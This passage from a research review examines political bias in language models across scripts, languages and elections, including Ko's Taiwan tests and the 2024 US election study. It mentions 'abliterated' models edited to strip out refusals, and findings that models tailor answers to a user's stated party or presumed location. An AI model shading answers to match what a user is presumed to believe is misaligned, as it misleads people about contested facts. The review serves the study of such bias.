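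Bolt, a model from the American company NVIDIA, gave "yes" a probability of 0.91 when Ko asked in simplified characters whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. The probability was 0.06 in traditional characters and 0.03 in English. Matching statements about Japan, New Zealand and South Korea showed no such gap, so the model wasn't simply more likely to agree in one script.

Ko also scored 16 pairs of opposing statements about Taiwan's status by subtracting the probability of "yes" for Beijing's position from the probability for Taiwan's. Bolt scored 0.58 in traditional characters and 0.05 in simplified ones. A score near zero means that the model agreed with both positions about equally, so the second score doesn't mean that it adopted Beijing's position overall.

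To see whether refusals explained the results, Ko compared each model with an "abliterated" version, edited to remove the internal signal that triggers refusals. Bolt's scores changed by at most 0.06. The edit had more effect on Qwen, a Chinese model, which stopped refusing questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and scored 0.21 to 0.34 higher. But its answers still reflected the Chinese government's position. It affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic in both scripts and in English, and it used Beijing's official names for the events of 1989 as its own.

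Ko then searched 740,000 Chinese web documents and found that text about Taiwan in simplified characters used terms reflecting Beijing's position 3.7 times as often as text in traditional characters did. This fits the training-data explanation but doesn't show whether the difference comes from repetition, censorship or sincere opinion.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), an earlier study by Ko, compared models' answers in traditional Chinese and English. Several Western models did worse in Chinese, while the Chinese model Qwen3 Max failed all ten questions in both languages. Like DeepSeek in the replication of the state media study, Qwen3 Max showed no gap because its answers favored the same side in both.

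### American politics and Western accounts

Within one country, both sides usually write in the same language, so researchers need comparisons other than those between languages. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. The study combined 573 basic questions with 22 ways of asking them, some of which added a remark such as "I am a Democrat".

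Every model's answers varied with such remarks. Gemini models varied most, followed by Claude and then GPT models. Answers varied most on questions about the candidates, campaign events and the significance of the election. However, the team measured how much the text of an answer changed, not whether it became more partisan or less accurate, so a polite reference to the user's party would count as a change.

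On 3 September, answers from several Claude and GPT models also shifted abruptly but slightly and stayed that way, although the models had no internet access. The change was prominent in predictions and simulated exit polls but not in answers about election procedure. Two competing companies are unlikely to have changed their models on the same day, and the version of Perplexity in the study also changed that day, so an adjustment to the researchers' own software may be the cause. A study that attributes a change over time to new web text would have to rule out such causes.

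The models most often associated Donald Trump with "divisive" and "corrupt", and Kamala Harris with "compassionate" and "honorable". These adjectives express judgements. The study didn't count how often each appeared beside a candidate's name in the training data, so it can't show whether repeated campaign language or news coverage produced the associations.

Evidence is scarcer where Western sources supply most of the text. The models' lean towards Ukraine in all 112 languages might reflect the large volume of Western reporting, the merits of the arguments or both. All nine models that Alali and colleagues tested in English agreed that American foreign policy is imperialist, so models don't simply repeat the US government's positions. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) found that a US model and GPT-4 favoured Japan's position on the Senkaku Islands,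 which Japan controls and China claims. In the dispute over the women whom Japan's wartime military forced into brothels, US and Chinese models tended to side with South Korea.

Waight and colleagues found what is still the clearest factual error in this direction, with models giving parents in other countries the American vaccination age. Steinert and Kazenwadel left out wars involving English-speaking countries because models perform better in English. A similar test of American airstrikes in Iraq or Afghanistan could show whether answers in English also report lower death counts than answers in Arabic or Pashto, but it would have to correct for that difference in performance.

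### Separating repetition from other causes

Newspapers write more about deaths in their own country than about deaths abroad, even when no government tells them to. Such honest differences in coverage could produce most of the gaps described here. Chupilkin's correlations fit this explanation as well as they fit propaganda, because people in countries that support Ukraine also write articles that support it. Checking local coverage against an independent record, as Steinert and Kazenwadel did, can show whether the coverage is wrong. They found a death toll in Turkish news for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes, but couldn't tell whether this was because of pressure on the press or a lack of interest.

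The amount of text in each language does not explain the result well. Arabic has far more speakers than Hebrew, while Kurdish has far fewer than Turkish, yet the gap favoured the attacker in both pairs.

Poor translation can make a model's answers differ between languages for reasons unrelated to training. Alali and colleagues translated most of their questions with one service but used another for Ukrainian. Their Ukrainian example asks whose side is justified in the war, while the Russian version asks roughly which side took part in it, so different answers wouldn't show bias. Converting only the script, as Ko did, avoids this, but few languages allow it.

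GPT-4's higher bias when it answered as a citizen shows that a model can tailor its answer to a presumed reader when told to. To test whether it also does so without being told, researchers could ask about Crimea in English while varying where the user claims to live, then keep the location fixed and vary the language. If location alone produced the whole difference, the model could have learned both accounts equally well and give whichever one fits the user's location. Ko's comparison doesn't rule this out, because a script is also a clue to where the reader lives.

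Post-training can also change the gap. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch found a bias of 94.2 per cent in BLOOM, an open base model with 7.1 billion parameters, and 37.1 per cent in a version fine-tuned to follow instructions, although both had the same pretraining text. Comparing base and post-trained versions in each language can show how large the gap was before post-training, as long as the base model can answer the questions.

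Censorship is the hardest cause to separate from repetition, because both change the balance of text in the same way. Suppose that 100 pages support Marenia's account of Ostrel and 100 support Tolvia's. If Marenian outlets copy their account onto 300 more pages, Marenia's share rises to 80 per cent. If censors instead delete 75 of the pages supporting Tolvia, Marenia's share also rises to 80 per cent. A model that reproduces these frequencies gives the same answer in both cases, so questioning it cannot reveal which one happened. In an open training set, researchers could expose the copying by grouping near-duplicates, but to find the deleted pages they would need older crawls or archives outside the censors' reach.

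None of the comparisons between languages varied the number of copies. The experiment suggested earlier, which trains several versions of one model on different forms of a political report, could vary it. To separate the effects of repetition and censorship, some versions would also need training text without the other side's pages. Asking every version the same questions in one language would rule out translation and tailoring as causes. The questions should cover control, legal status and wording separately, since a model might start calling the capture of Ostrel a liberation long before it gets the death toll wrong.
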